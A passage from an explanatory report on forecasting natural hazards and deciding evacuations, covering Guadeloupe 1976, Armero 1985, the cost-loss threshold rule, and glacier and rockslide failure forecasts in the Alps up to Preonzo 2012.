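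Hincks and colleagues cite an estimate that the evacuation cost 342 million US dollars, about 60% of the island's annual economic output. This was roughly 4,600 dollars for each person ordered out, excluding livestock and uninsured belongings. The administrative capital, Basse-Terre, also lost business permanently, because the evacuation sped up an existing plan to move banana exports to another port.

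The Guadeloupe evacuation was a false alarm, but part of it was necessary anyway. Komorowski and colleagues point out that gas and ash would have forced people out of the districts nearest the volcano and downwind of it, whatever the magma did. The dispute is about how many people had to leave and for how long.

### Nevado del Ruiz: a map, a warning and no evacuation

Nevado del Ruiz is 5,389 metres high and had about 25 square kilometres of snow and ice on top. Even a modest eruption can melt enough ice to send a lahar, a fast mudflow of water, soil and rock, down the river valleys. The US Geological Survey's *Deadly Lahars from Nevado del Ruiz, Colombia* dates the first clear unrest to November 1984. Few Colombians knew what to expect, since the last major eruption had been in 1595, according to the US National Research Council's *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*. About a month before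 the disaster, the Colombian geological institute, INGEOMINAS, circulated a hazard map. A version in *Nevado del Ruiz Volcano*, another Geological Survey page, marks mudflow danger in the valley where Armero stood.

The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) reconstructs 13 November 1985 from interviews and written accounts, which disagree on some details.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
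| About 3 p.m. | A steam explosion sends up a column of black ash |
| About 4 p.m. | The news reaches the regional civil defence director in Ibagué; the regional head of INGEOMINAS advises him to prepare evacuations |
| 5 to 7 p.m. | Ash falls on Armero; the regional emergency committee meets and names Armero among the towns to prepare |
| About 7:30 p.m. | The Red Cross in Ibagué reportedly orders Armero's evacuation by radio |
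| Just after 9 p.m. | The main eruption begins and melts part of the ice cap |
| About 9:45 p.m. | The regional director learns of the eruption and tries to radio Armero to order an evacuation, but can't get through |
| About 10:30 p.m. | A lahar hits Chinchiná, on the other side of the mountain; nearby towns radio Armero that it should evacuate |
| After 11 p.m. | The lahar reaches Armero |

Local officials may have had up to an hour and three quarters after the eruption to sound a general alarm, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in under half an hour. But a storm had cut the electricity on and off all evening, and earlier in the day a priest and local radio had reportedly told people to stay calm and indoors. The mayor reportedly expected the mud to move slowly enough to give him time to act. According to some accounts, he was saying over his amateur radio that he saw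 little danger when the flow swept him away. Pannell (2025), in *Colombia marks 40 years since deadliest volcano eruption in a century*, puts the total death toll at about 25,000, including more than 70% of Armero's people.

Barry Voight, who had extended the failure law for slopes to volcanoes, also studied the decisions made at Ruiz in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (1990). He concluded that scientists had foreseen the hazard correctly but could not reliably warn exactly when it would strike. The government would not accept the economic or political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm, so it took the "calculated risk" of waiting for certainty. Voight blamed the outcome on misjudgment, indecision and bureaucratic shortsightedness.

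Fear of a false alarm explains the months before the eruption better than the last evening. It was one reason why nobody had cleared Armero earlier, in daylight and with working telephones. By half past seven that evening, regional officials apparently did want the town to leave, but the order from Ibagué did not reach the residents. Officials had planned a meeting for 15 November, two days after the disaster, to settle how to pass a warning to them. The National Research Council doubts that a vague call to leave would have worked in the dark and the rain.

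### The cost-loss rule

Marzocchi and Woo observed in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (2007) that a few people usually make evacuation decisions by personal judgment. They proposed a rule from economics instead, which they give in full in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (2009).

Let C be the cost of evacuating, L the loss that the evacuation would avert, and P the probability that the event happens during the period of the evacuation. Evacuating costs C whether or not the event happens. Staying costs L if it happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the average cost of staying is P × L. Evacuating is cheaper on average when P × L is greater than C, which means when

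P > C/L

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. To calculate it, someone has to express lives and money in the same unit. Let R be the cost of the evacuation per person, V the amount that society is willing to pay to save one life, and E the share of the evacuees who would die if they stayed. For N people, C is N × R and L is N × E × V. N cancels, which leaves

C/L = R / (E × V)

The threshold therefore depends on how much each person loses by leaving and how deadly it would be to stay, not on the number of residents. Woo (2008) had already expressed evacuation criteria in terms of E, the share of evacuees whose lives are saved by the order.

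For Vesuvius, Marzocchi and Woo put the cost of three months away at 8,000 euros a person. They derived V, the value of a life, from an Italian programme that offered families 30,000 euros, or about 8,600 euros a person, to move out of the danger zone. A long-term resident had roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implied a value of about 860,000 euros per life, which they rounded down to a minimum of 800,000. They set E at about 10%, based on simulations of pyroclastic flows and allowing for people who would not leave. The threshold is therefore 8,000 / (0.1 × 800,000), or 10%. By this calculation, officials should evacuate the zone around Vesuvius even when there is a 90% chance that nothing will happen.

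### A village of 300

A hypothetical Swiss village of 300 people lies below an unstable mountainside. Housing and feeding the residents elsewhere costs 150 francs per person per day, so a 14-day evacuation costs 300 × 150 × 14 = 630,000 francs. If the slope collapsed onto the occupied village, half the residents would die. With each life valued at 7 million francs, the loss would be 150 × 7 million = 1.05 billion francs.

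630,000 / 1,050,000,000 = 0.0006

The village should therefore leave if the chance of a collapse in those 14 days is above 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700. Most people would expect an evacuation only at much higher odds. The 7 million francs is an assumption, nearly nine times the Italian minimum of 800,000 euros, so the table also gives the threshold for the lower figure, treating a franc as equal to a euro.

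| Assumptions | Threshold |
|---|---|
| As above: 14 days, half would die, 7 million a life | 0.06% |
| One in ten would die | 0.3% |
| 90 days away | 0.39% |
| 800,000 a life | 0.53% |
| All three changes together | 17% |

The threshold depends so heavily on these inputs that a single figure for all hazards would make little sense. A short evacuation is justified even at a very low probability if the event would kill most people in the area, while a long evacuation of a wide area where few would die needs a probability closer to one in two or one in six.

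Armero was an extreme case of the first kind. Marzocchi and Woo's V is about 25 years of average income. If the same ratio held in Colombia, a night in the hills cost each person a day's income, and 70% of people would have died if they stayed home, then evacuating for that night was justified at a probability of about 1 in 6,000. A steam explosion on 11 September ended official doubts about the danger. Keeping the town empty for the nine weeks between then and the disaster would have been justified at a probability of about 1%. Nine weeks away would harm a farming town by more than the lost income, but even at five times the cost, a probability of 5% would have been enough.

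The case for evacuating Guadeloupe was less clear-cut. At Tomblin's probability of 12.5%, and if the feared eruption would have killed one in ten of the 73,600 evacuees had they stayed, the order saved an expected 920 lives (0.125 × 0.1 × 73,600). At a total cost of 342 million dollars, that is about 370,000 dollars per life in 1976 money. If half the evacuees would have died, the figure is about 74,000 dollars. The prefect had no estimate of either the final cost or the share who would die.

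### Where the probability comes from

The inverse velocity method gives a date rather than the probability that the cost-loss rule needs. On a slope with a long record, forecasters might count how often similar accelerations ended in collapse. No such count exists for a volcano whose last large eruption was four centuries earlier, so experts have to estimate the probability.

Hincks and colleagues tested how a careful version of this could have informed the prefect. They used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links hidden conditions, such as rising magma, to observable signs, such as earthquakes, gas and glass in the ash. Over two days in November 2007, seven volcanologists estimated how likely each sign was under each hidden condition, giving a low, a middle and a high figure each time. The researchers combined the estimates with equal weight and entered the observations from 1975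 to 1977. They ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, so that the result reflected the uncertainty in the estimates.

A simple example with invented figures shows the arithmetic. Tomblin's 25% chance that magma is present equals odds of 1 to 3. Suppose laboratories report fresh glass 80% of the time when magma is present and, by mistake, 20% of the time when it isn't. A report of fresh glass is then four times as likely with magma as without, so it raises the odds to 4 to 3, or a 57% chance. The chance of a large eruption, taken as half the chance of magma, rises from 12.5% to about 29%. A single laboratory result can more than double the estimated chance of a large eruption, and the one in Guadeloupe was wrong.

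Until early July 1976, the network's probability of a magmatic eruption within three months was very low, almost certainly under 1%. After the July explosion, the middle estimate rose to about 30%. It dipped slightly in mid-August, when the prefect ordered the evacuation, and peaked at the end of the month. For 31 August, the average estimates were about 40% for a magmatic eruption or blast and 50% for no eruption. Hincks and colleagues concluded that the decision to evacuate was rational and defensible, and that the evidence did not justify the very definite views some scientists held at the time.

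The cost-loss rule supports that conclusion, since 30% is well above the 10% threshold for Vesuvius. But the 30% figure is uncertain. The late-August peak included the mistaken glass report, and the experts knew how the crisis had ended and could not fully set that knowledge aside. Hincks and colleagues call their own questioning of the experts rather perfunctory and say that some of the probabilities may be too high. One of the four experts had worked in Guadeloupe during the crisis and another had later run its observatory. We can't tell from the absence of an eruption whether its probability was 10% or 40%. The study more convincingly rules out near-certainty in either direction, which both Tazieff and the prefect had offered the public.

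A crisis team could use the same approach without two days of discussion. In 1995 and 1996, experts on Montserrat often produced such estimates within a couple of hours, according to Hincks and colleagues. *Santorini unrest 2011–2012* (Aspinall and Woo, 2014) describes a rapid version made for the British government during the unrest at the Greek volcano.

### Why officials wait for higher odds

Few officials would empty the invented village at odds of 1 in 1,700. If they always evacuated at exactly those odds, they would order about 1,700 evacuations of 14 days for each collapse, a total of 64 years away from home. The 64 years are still worth it under the rule, which uses the same cost of 2,100 francs a person for every fortnight, but the real cost per fortnight would rise long before then. Farmers can't leave their animals for months, businesses lose customers for good, and a long absence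 can empty a village without any collapse, which is the fear at Brienz/Brinzauls in Switzerland. People may also stop obeying, a risk that Norwegian authorities had to manage at Veslemannen through years of repeated evacuations.

Marzocchi and Woo acknowledge such losses, including the loss of trust in scientists, which they would address mainly through public education. It would be better to count the losses in C, which their framework allows. That would raise the threshold, perhaps by a lot, but someone would have to estimate by how much. In Guadeloupe the losses included the decline of a port town, which a lodging budget would not have covered.

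The probabilities are harder to estimate. A threshold of 0.06% is of little use if experts can't tell 0.05% from 0.5%, and in August 1976 their estimates ranged from almost nil to almost certain. For the village, the rule means in practice that any serious sign of acceleration is enough reason to leave. When the threshold is 10% or more, the accuracy of the estimate matters much more, as Tomblin's 12.5% shows.

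Officials and scientists also think about blame. In exercises that simulated eruptions near Naples and Auckland, some volcanologists held off calling for an evacuation until the probability was reasonably high. Marzocchi and Woo explain this partly by self-interest, since no scientist wants to answer for a false alarm made without full evidence. A 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow may look too low to a scientist and intolerably high to someone living in its path. Marzocchi and Woo want governments to fix the threshold before a crisis, so that an inquiry can check the reasoning afterwards instead of looking for someone to punish for the outcome. This would protect a prefect in the position of Guadeloupe's in 1976. It would give less protection to officials who lost a town after deciding not to evacuate because the probability was below the threshold. Vajont's engineers, who had no threshold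 to follow, were blamed after the disaster there.

The rule also allows measures short of a full evacuation. The old and the sick are more likely to die and slower to move, so their threshold is lower and they should leave first. On 13 August the prefect moved them out two hours before he ordered most other people in the area to leave. Officials can also calculate the threshold separately for each district. In September 1976 a new risk map rated two of Guadeloupe's evacuated districts as much less threatened, and people started returning there while the other evacuees stayed away.

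Marzocchi and Woo compare evacuating now with waiting for one more bulletin. Evacuating now wastes C if the danger then fades, while waiting leads to more deaths if the danger grows and fewer people can get out in time. If the danger is as likely to rise as to fall, officials should evacuate now when the delay would trap an extra share of the population larger than C/L. At a threshold of 10%, that share is one person in ten. For the village of 300, it is less than one person. At Armero, darkness, a storm and failing power after the ash fell reduced the share of people who could still get out while officials deliberated.

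Lost trust is the hardest harm to measure in Marzocchi and Woo's approach. Gillet, Daudé and colleagues (2023), in *La Soufrière de Guadeloupe*, surveyed and interviewed people on the island in 2020 and 2021 and found distrust of the government and widespread ignorance of how an evacuation would work. The 1976 evacuation can't be the only cause, since resentment of rule from Paris predates the crisis. But some islanders still believe that officials exaggerated the danger in 1976 for political reasons, and the volcano has been restless again since 1992.

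## Hanging glaciers in the Alps: Weisshorn, Trift, Planpincieux and Marmolada

A hanging glacier sits on a steep mountain face, often ending at a cliff, and every few years or decades a large piece of its front breaks off and falls as an ice avalanche. These glaciers are a simpler test of the failure law than Monte Toc was, because ice is a single material and the same glacier often fails repeatedly in a similar way. Forecasters have predicted the date of a collapse to within about a week on some hanging glaciers, but the same methods have helped little on others. The difference depends largely on the temperature of the ice where it touches the rock.

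### Frozen beds and sliding beds

On the highest faces the ice is frozen to the rock all year, so it can't slide and moves only by deforming and cracking inside. This helps forecasters, as Troilo (2023) explains in *Glacial risks monitoring and management*, because damage is the likely cause if the ice speeds up over weeks. Snow thickens the glacier until the ice just above the rock can no longer carry the load. The front then breaks off and the cycle starts again.

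Ice at its melting point slides on water, which drains through passages under the glacier. When rain or a hot spell sends down more water than the passages can carry, the ice speeds up for a while and then slows, much like the Rütan dei Sass rockslide. These changes can make records of a glacier's movement much harder to interpret. In *On the predictability of ice avalanches*, Pralong, Birrer and colleagues (2005) found that the Eiger hanging glacier sped up and slowed down once a day, probably because the sliding at its base changed between day and night.

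A review by Faillettaz, Funk and Vincent, *Avalanching glacier instabilities* (2015), sorts unstable glaciers by their beds. If the bed is frozen, speed and cracking follow a typical pattern, and a forecast is possible. If the bed has partly thawed, no clear, easily detectable warning signs are known, and the only way to detect a developing instability is to track the bed's temperature over time. Steep glacier tongues that are thawed throughout go through "active phases" of fast sliding, which last days or weeks in the melting season and only rarely end in a major collapse. One such collapse, at the Allalin glacier in Switzerland on 30 August 1965, killed 88 people at the construction site of the Mattmark dam.

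### The Weisshorn, 1973 and 2005

The north-east face of the Weisshorn carries ice on a slope of 45 to 50 degrees, about 2,500 metres above the Swiss village of Randa. In winter, falling ice can set off much larger snow avalanches. Records list about 20 damaging or threatening falls since 1636, three of which killed a total of 51 people.

In the summer of 1972 observers noticed that about 500,000 cubic metres of ice were coming loose. The surveyor Flotron and the glaciologist Röthlisberger tracked its speed with a theodolite, an instrument that measures angles from a distance, and later with an extensometer across the highest crevasse. Flotron fitted this curve to the speeds:

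v(t) = v₀ + a / (tc − t)^m

Here v₀ is a constant background speed, tc is the critical time at which the curve reaches infinity, and a and m set the size and sharpness of the acceleration. Like the general failure law, the curve doesn't require inverse speed to fall in a straight line. His published fit puts tc at day 322 of the record. The ice fell on day 306, when it was moving at about 1.2 metres a day, so the fitted date was 16 days late, the unsafe kind of error that Voight later warned about. Only about a third of the expected ice came down.

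By 2005 the glacier had grown back, and a second team installed seven reflectors on the ice. An automatic theodolite 6 kilometres away across the valley measured them every two hours. At that distance, a tiny error in the angle shifts the calculated position by 40 centimetres. The team therefore assumed that each reflector moved in a straight line and used only the measured distance, which cut the error to about 9 millimetres. The upper reflectors moved steadily at about 10 centimetres a day while the lower ones accelerated, which showed roughly how much ice was unstable. About 120,000 cubic metres broke off on 24 March and another 400,000 on 31 March.

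A seismometer in the ice recorded the cracking. Two days before the first fall, the daily count of icequakes above a set size rose tenfold. In *Icequakes coupled with surface displacements for predicting glacier break-off*, Faillettaz, Sornette and Funk (2010) also found shorter waits between icequakes, a different mix of small and large ones, and a different pattern in the waiting times. They divide the approach to failure into a stable phase of scattered damage and a dangerous phase in which large icequakes occur in cascades. Icequakes can be recorded through cloud, whereas bad weather stopped the theodolite in the last week, when its readings mattered most. But nobody can tell from the count how much ice is about to fall. The recorder also failed after the first break-off, so nobody knows how the cracking changed before the larger one.

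### The log-periodic power law

The 2005 measurements also showed a wobble around the smooth acceleration. The ice ran slightly ahead of the fitted curve, then slightly behind it, and the swings came faster as the break-off approached. Lüthi had found the same pattern in 2003 when he reanalysed the 1973 Weisshorn data, and Pralong's group found it on the Mönch, another Swiss hanging glacier. They described it with a formula that Sornette and Sammis had proposed for earthquakes in 1995. For the distance s that a point on the ice has moved by time t, it can take this form:

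s(t) = s₀ + u·t + a·(tc − t)^(−m) · [1 + C · sin(2π · ln(tc − t) / ln λ + D)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s₀ | Constant that depends on where the measurements start |
| u | Steady speed of the stable ice further up |
| a, m | Size and sharpness of the acceleration |
| tc | Critical time, when the formula gives an infinite distance |
| C | Size of the swings, relative to the accelerating part of the movement |
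| λ | Factor by which the remaining time shrinks from one swing to the next |
| D | Phase, which sets when the swings peak |

Without the square bracket, this is the ordinary failure law written for distance instead of speed, with m = (2 − α)/(α − 1), so α = 1.8 gives m = 0.25. The bracket adds the swings, which are called log-periodic because they are regular in the logarithm of the remaining time, tc − t. Each time the remaining time shrinks by the factor λ, its logarithm drops by ln λ and the sine completes one cycle.

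This rhythm can be used to estimate the date. If λ is 2 and the swings peak on days 0, 8 and 12, the gaps are 8 and 4 days. The next peaks should then come on days 14, 15 and 15.5, converging on day 16, which is the estimated date. The smooth part of the curve gives a second, independent estimate.

Ignoring the swings can also make a forecast less accurate, because the last few readings have the most influence on the fitted date. The forecast comes out too early if those readings lie above the trend and too late if they lie below it. Pralong and colleagues fitted both versions to readings from three reflectors about 30 metres apart on the same block of the Mönch glacier. The block broke off in stages, around day 107.

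| Reflector | Critical time without swings | Critical time with swings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | day 120.8 | day 108.5 |
| 2 | day 135.6 | day 106.5 |
| 3 | day 141.8 | day 108.0 |

The three dates agree to within about two days when the swings are included, whereas without them the dates are spread over three weeks and all are at least two weeks late. This is a large improvement, although it comes from a back-analysis of one block. The result also complicates the division between frozen and sliding ice, because boreholes had found most of the Mönch glacier's ice at its melting point.

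Sceptics have good reasons to distrust a curve like this. It has eight adjustable parameters, three more than the version without swings, so it can fit meaningless fluctuations. A record that runs from 30 days to one week before the critical time contains only about two full swings if λ is 2. The standard test for the rhythm requires the true critical time, so analysts can run it only after the collapse. Pralong and colleagues saw clear swings in only one of the three glaciers they studied. They also cite Zöller and Hainzl, who found a 20% chance that random, simulated earthquakes would show the same kind of acceleration as the one reported before large real ones.

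The best defence of the formula is that a forecaster can set λ in advance, because the Weisshorn, the Mönch and a third glacier on the Grandes Jorasses all gave a value close to 2. The swings on the Mönch had the same timing at all three reflectors, and on the Weisshorn the stable ice next to the unstable block showed none. A possible mechanism is that, in a set of parallel cracks, the longest ones relieve the stress on their neighbours and stop them growing. In theory, repeated thinning out of the cracks in this way produces a factor of 2. But Faillettaz acknowledged in 2026 that the physical origin is still under debate, and setting λ in advance still leaves seven numbers to fit. Lei and Sornette have since tested the formula statistically on many landslides.

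### A forecast made in time: the Whymper serac, 2014

The method had its first real-time test on the Grandes Jorasses glacier, in the Italian part of the Mont Blanc massif. The Whymper serac is a block of hanging ice at about 4,000 metres, above the hamlet of Planpincieux. In 1993 some 80,000 cubic metres of ice fell from it and killed eight mountaineers, but did not reach the valley. In 1998 about 150,000 cubic metres fell and reached the valley floor without doing damage. Boreholes showed that the bed was frozen.

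*Time forecast of a break-off event from a hanging glacier* (Faillettaz, Funk and Vagliasindi, 2016) describes the 2014 break-off. A new crevasse opened behind the front in 2008, and the team measured reflectors on the ice from 2010. From mid-August 2014 they fitted the log-periodic formula every day. They forecast when the fitted speed would reach 0.5 and 1 metre a day, rather than using tc, because earlier break-offs had come at between 0.5 and 1.2 metres a day. By 16 September the forecast dates were 23 September for the lower speed and 29 September for the higher. The authorities closed the danger area about a week ahead. One part of the serac fell on 23 September and the rest on 29 September, 105,000 cubic metres in all, and none of it reached the valley.

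The exact match was partly luck. The team chose the two speeds arbitrarily, and the serac took almost a week to accelerate from one to the other, so a different choice would have moved the forecast by days. The formula first gave a critical time of 3 October, with a margin of about five days. Refitting the curve with data up to the collapse moved the critical time to 10 October, outside that margin. The stated margins therefore cover scatter in the readings but not small errors in the formula. The forecast was still useful because it gave officials the period they needed for keeping people away.

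Measurements had to be accurate because the swings were only about 5 centimetres a week before the break-off, though they reached 40 at the end. Faillettaz and colleagues added random errors of up to 5 centimetres to one reflector's record, which ended a week before the first fall. The forecast moved by only about a day, but its margin of error grew from 6 days to 34. They recommend measuring to within 2.5 centimetres and treating a speed of 0.4 metres a day as the start of the dangerous period. Like Pralong's group, they couldn't tell from the speeds whether the ice would fall all at once or in pieces, which largely determines how far it runs.

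Troilo counts two successful forecasts of the serac breaking off, in 1998 and 2014. It broke off again in autumn 2020. He adds that the method works only while most of the bed stays frozen, and recent measurements show that the bed is warming.

### Three decisions

Between 2017 and 2022, officials had to decide whether to evacuate the area below three other Alpine glaciers. They had a usable forecast for only one.

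| | Trift, Switzerland, 2017 | Planpincieux, Italy, 2019 and 2020 | Marmolada, Italy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice thought unstable | about 500,000 m³ | 250,000 to 300,000 m³ in 2019; 500,000 m³ in 2020 | no estimate |
| Ice that fell | about 300,000 m³, in pieces | no collapse of the feared size | about 64,000 m³ |
| Highest measured speed | 3.6 m/day | about 2 m/day | none measured |
| Reason for the order | forecast of failure within 24 hours | rapid sliding below a large crevasse | no order |
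| Lead time | less than a day | no failure to measure from | none |
| Who decided | local crisis team | mayor of Courmayeur in 2019, local authorities in 2020 | nobody |

### Trift: one night away from home

The Trift glacier lies on the north-west face of the Weissmies, above the resort of Saas-Grund. Ice began breaking off it in the summer of 2014, and that October the authorities closed the area for three weeks, according to the AFP report *Swiss authorities warn of glacier collapse, evacuate area* (2017). They also installed a ground radar on the roof of a cable-car station. Over the next two and a half years, operators used it to predict several small falls hours to days ahead. No large collapse occurred in that time, and the unstable ice slowed down during an unusually warm summer.

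The radar cost about 400 francs a day. In April 2017 those paying for it had it removed and relied on a high-resolution camera, which works only in daylight and clear weather. In August the camera images showed the ice speeding up, but bad weather hid the glacier from 1 to 4 September. The Local reported that Martin Funk, the glaciologist advising the authorities, insisted on getting a radar back. The last one in Switzerland had just gone to Bondo after a huge rockfall in August, so the company brought one from Germany. It began operating on 7 September, three days before the collapse.

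Geopraevent's *Correct prediction of glacier collapse with radar measurements* (2017) reports that the radar first measured a speed of 80 centimetres a day, and that the speed had doubled two days later. A straight inverse velocity line through only those two values forecasts failure after two more days, on 11 September. The team had readings every few minutes and could make a more accurate forecast. Around noon on 9 September, its inverse velocity plot pointed to a large failure within about 24 hours, according to *Monitoring of the Weissmies Glacier before the Failure Event* (Meier, Jacquemart and colleagues, 2018). The crisis team evacuated 220 people. Early the next morning the ice came down in several pieces over about ten minutes and stopped on the glacier below. Associated Press (2017) reported that residents went home the same day and that the last unstable part fell the following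 night.

The evacuation was an easy decision by the cost-loss rule. At 150 francs per person per day, the figure assumed for the invented Swiss village, one night away for 220 people costs 33,000 francs. If a single large fall would have killed half of them, and each life counts as 7 million francs, the order was worth giving if the chance of such a fall was at least about 1 in 23,000. Keeping the absence short was harder. Three weeks away would have cost nearly 700,000 francs at the same rate, about twice the price of running the radar from 2014 to 2017. Removing the radar for five months saved roughly 60,000 francs and nearly left the village without a precise forecast. Bruno Ruppen, the head of the commune, said afterwards that it "could not have gone better". The journalist Lukas Denzler reported that the canton had paid about half of the monitoring costs and the commune about 35%.

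Trift doesn't fit neatly into either the frozen or the thawed type. Meier and colleagues think its bed was changing from frozen to melting. The 2015 review reported no clear warning signs for glaciers of this type, yet Trift accelerated steadily for weeks. It was moving at more than 3 metres a day when it broke, at least two and a half times as fast as the Weisshorn or the Whymper serac. A threshold of 0.5 metres a day, taken from those glaciers, would have triggered the evacuation at least two days earlier. In 2019 the camera gave enough warning for the safety authority to close hiking trails on 29 June, three nights before about 150,000 cubic metres fell, according to Geopraevent's *Image analysis identifies Trift glacier collapse early* (2019).

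### Planpincieux: two alarms and no collapse

The Planpincieux glacier lies on the same mountain as the Whymper serac, lower down and above the same hamlet. Its right-hand lobe slides on meltwater down a 32-degree slope and ends at a cliff, where ice falls off all summer. A camera across the valley has photographed it since 2013. Between 2014 and 2018, researchers recorded several sudden accelerations that followed the ordinary power law and ended in a break-off, but they saw no log-periodic swings. Every acceleration that ended this way had started at 30 centimetres a day or more and sped up by at least 3 centimetres a day each day over five days. The glacier passed both values without a collapse only once, and even then a block had come loose and was leaning on the rock.

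Those values work for falls of up to some tens of thousands of cubic metres. The block that caused concern in September 2019 was several times larger, and a wide crevasse had separated it from the rest of the glacier. In *Ice avalanche risk management from the Planpincieux Glacier*, Perret, Troilo and colleagues (2020) list four conditions that had existed before every known collapse of this kind: a steep bed, marked accelerations and slowdowns, water spread widely under the ice, and a large, heavily cracked mass. All four were present, and on 24 September the mayor closed roads and ordered people out of the danger area. The immediate danger passed when the weather cooled.

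On 5 August 2020, in the middle of the tourist season, the authorities closed the valley road again and evacuated 75 people, about 20 of them locals, for at least 72 hours. The unstable part was moving at about 2 metres a day, ten times as fast as the ice above it. One resident called the blockade "a joke". The large mass did not collapse this time either.

Both evacuations were false alarms, as the review's account of active phases would lead one to expect. The four conditions appear before the rare collapses but can also appear in summers without one, so they are a poor guide to the odds of a collapse. Officials still had reason to evacuate, because simulations of a large collapse showed ice reaching the valley floor and the road, and moving 75 people for three days is a small enough disruption to be justified even if a collapse is unlikely. The simulations were limited because the teams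 calibrated them on avalanches from 2017 to 2020, all far smaller than the one they feared.

Perret, Troilo and Segor, in *Monitoring and research in a site subject to glacial risk*, call forecasting this kind of collapse very complex, if not impossible, and expect more summers when the glacier moves too fast for the valley to stay open. The region now combines forecasts with an alarm. Gusmeroli, Perret and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Meets Science*, describe how the ground radar runs day and night, has measured summer speeds of up to 10 metres a week, and sends messages when the movement crosses set thresholds. Since 2020 a second radar has detected ice avalanches as they fall and switched traffic lights on the road to red. Like the one at the Illgraben, this alarm helps people on the road more than people in the houses.

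### Marmolada: no forecast to act on

On 3 July 2022 about 64,000 cubic metres of ice broke away near the top of the Marmolada, the highest mountain in the Dolomites, and killed 11 people on a popular climbing route. The ice was a remnant of a shrinking glacier, and meltwater had probably built up pressure in a crevasse and beneath the ice. The day before, the temperature near the summit had reached about 10°C.

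Nobody was measuring the movement of the Marmolada ice before it collapsed. A crevasse was visible above the part that fell, and meltwater was running, but both are common on Alpine glaciers in July. Prosecutors in Trento opened an inquiry and later asked for it to be closed, arguing that the collapse had been unforeseeable. The Vajont engineers, by contrast, had three years of measurements they could have acted on. After the Marmolada disaster, the authorities closed the mountain and brought in radars to monitor the remaining ice.

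The collapse was smaller than the 105,000 cubic metres that fell harmlessly from the Whymper serac in 2014. It killed people because they were directly below, as the eight mountaineers had been in 1993. Monitoring programmes have mostly protected villages and roads, which only large collapses threaten. Much smaller falls can kill climbers, and many more glaciers can produce them.

Faillettaz suggested in 2026 that networks of seismic sensors could help detect brittle failures that give only weak signs. If several sensors record cracking at once, the source is more likely to be a growing rupture than local noise. A second technique measures how fast background vibrations travel through the ground, since opening cracks slow them down. It has picked up subtle changes in some rock masses before they failed. For ice, both techniques are still more proposals than working warning systems, and someone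 would have to decide where to put the sensors. In 2020, Denzler counted about 80 potentially dangerous glaciers in the canton of Valais, which was closely monitoring three of them: Trift, the Weisshorn and the neighbouring Bis glacier.

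## Preonzo 2012 and Bingham Canyon 2013: how alert thresholds are set

The forest service of the Swiss canton of Ticino had measured one widening crack in the cliff above the village of Preonzo for 21 years when the rock in front of it collapsed on 15 May 2012. The cliff stood more than a kilometre above the valley floor, with an industrial zone, a main road and the A2 motorway at its foot. Unlike the Marmolada, it had instruments, which sent the service a warning whenever the movement passed a set speed, and the industrial zone was empty when the rock fell. A year later, staff at the Bingham Canyon copper mine in Utah left the pit hours before a slide about 200 times larger.

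### Twenty years above an industrial zone

Rock from the same slope had probably destroyed part of Preonzo in the 18th century. The forest service began measuring the crack by hand in 1991 and later installed five extensometers across it. The alarm dates come mainly from Canton Ticino's *Stanziamento di un credito di fr. 3'215'031.-- per il sussidiamento della delocalizzazione* (2013), a request to the cantonal parliament for money to move firms out of the zone.

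The crack opened faster in 1998, and the first evacuation followed. The chronology lists no rockfall that year, so the evacuation was a false alarm. In May 2002, after heavy rain, 150,000 cubic metres of rock fell in a series of smaller collapses over seven hours. The workers had already left, and *Hazard assessment and runout analysis for an unstable rock slope* (Willenberg, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2009) counts this as a successful prediction.

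The record for 2010 is less clear. According to the chronology, the third evacuation lasted from 3 to 6 May, and 30,000 cubic metres fell three days later, on 9 May. But Canton Ticino's *Frana di Roscioro, sopralluogo dei Consiglieri di Stato* (2010), a press release of 12 May, mentions firms that were still closed and might reopen the following Monday. Either officials evacuated the zone again or the chronology has the wrong dates.

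The canton approved the zone's extension under this slope in steps between 1995 and 1998, when the crack was moving slowly and the danger seemed too small to forbid building. In August 2002, three months after the big fall, it told the commune to stop new factories. Canton Ticino's *Frana di Roscioro, Comune di Preonzo* (2009) called a collapse probable within the next few years and announced a stop to building permits. It added that constant monitoring would give officials time to prepare. The following year a government working group studied whether to move the firms and advised keeping them where they were, partly because the warning system allowed the forest service to guarantee the workers' safety under precise conditions.

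Studies and monitoring were cheap compared with the alternatives, at about 64,000 francs a year between 1997 and 2012. The commune paid a fifth of this.

### The alarms of May 2012

By 2012 a total station in the valley was also measuring 14 reflectors on the rock face every 20 minutes. Geologists had derived three alert levels from the slope's record: pre-alarm, public alarm and evacuation. Each extensometer had three threshold speeds, but sources differ on the values. One list gives 3 mm a day, 5 mm a day and 5 mm an hour, while an analysis of one extensometer uses 1 mm a day, 3 mm an hour and 5 mm an hour. The reflectors had a single threshold of 50 mm a day, because the front of the cliff usually moved faster than the crack opened.

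The lowest thresholds were just high enough that daily movement caused by temperature did not trigger them. The geologists could set them this low because the automatic messages went to them and not to the factories. From early April one extensometer's readings stayed above its lowest threshold, so the geologists learned nothing new from the messages and began checking the data more often, whether or not an alarm had arrived.

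| Date in 2012 | Movement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Far above normal since April | A ground radar is running; a crisis team forms at about this time |
| 6 May | Speeds triple after days of rain | The team evacuates the factories and closes the nearest road |
| 8 May | The rain stops and the crack slows | The team lifts the measures to avoid business losses |
| 12 May | The crack speeds up again | Second evacuation |
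| 13 and 14 May | Sharp acceleration | Radar operators forecast failure for the evening of 14 May or during 15 May |
| 15 May, early morning | The cliff collapses | Nobody is hurt and no building is damaged |

The radar record casts some doubt on the decision on 8 May. According to Geopraevent's *Rockfall monitoring in Preonzo May 2012*, the movement reached 3 mm an hour on 6 and 7 May and did not slow when the weather improved. It continued at 4 mm an hour until 13 May. That is 96 mm a day, nearly twice the threshold for the reflectors but under the top extensometer threshold of 5 mm an hour. If the radar was right, the slope had stopped accelerating but was still moving when people went back to work below it.

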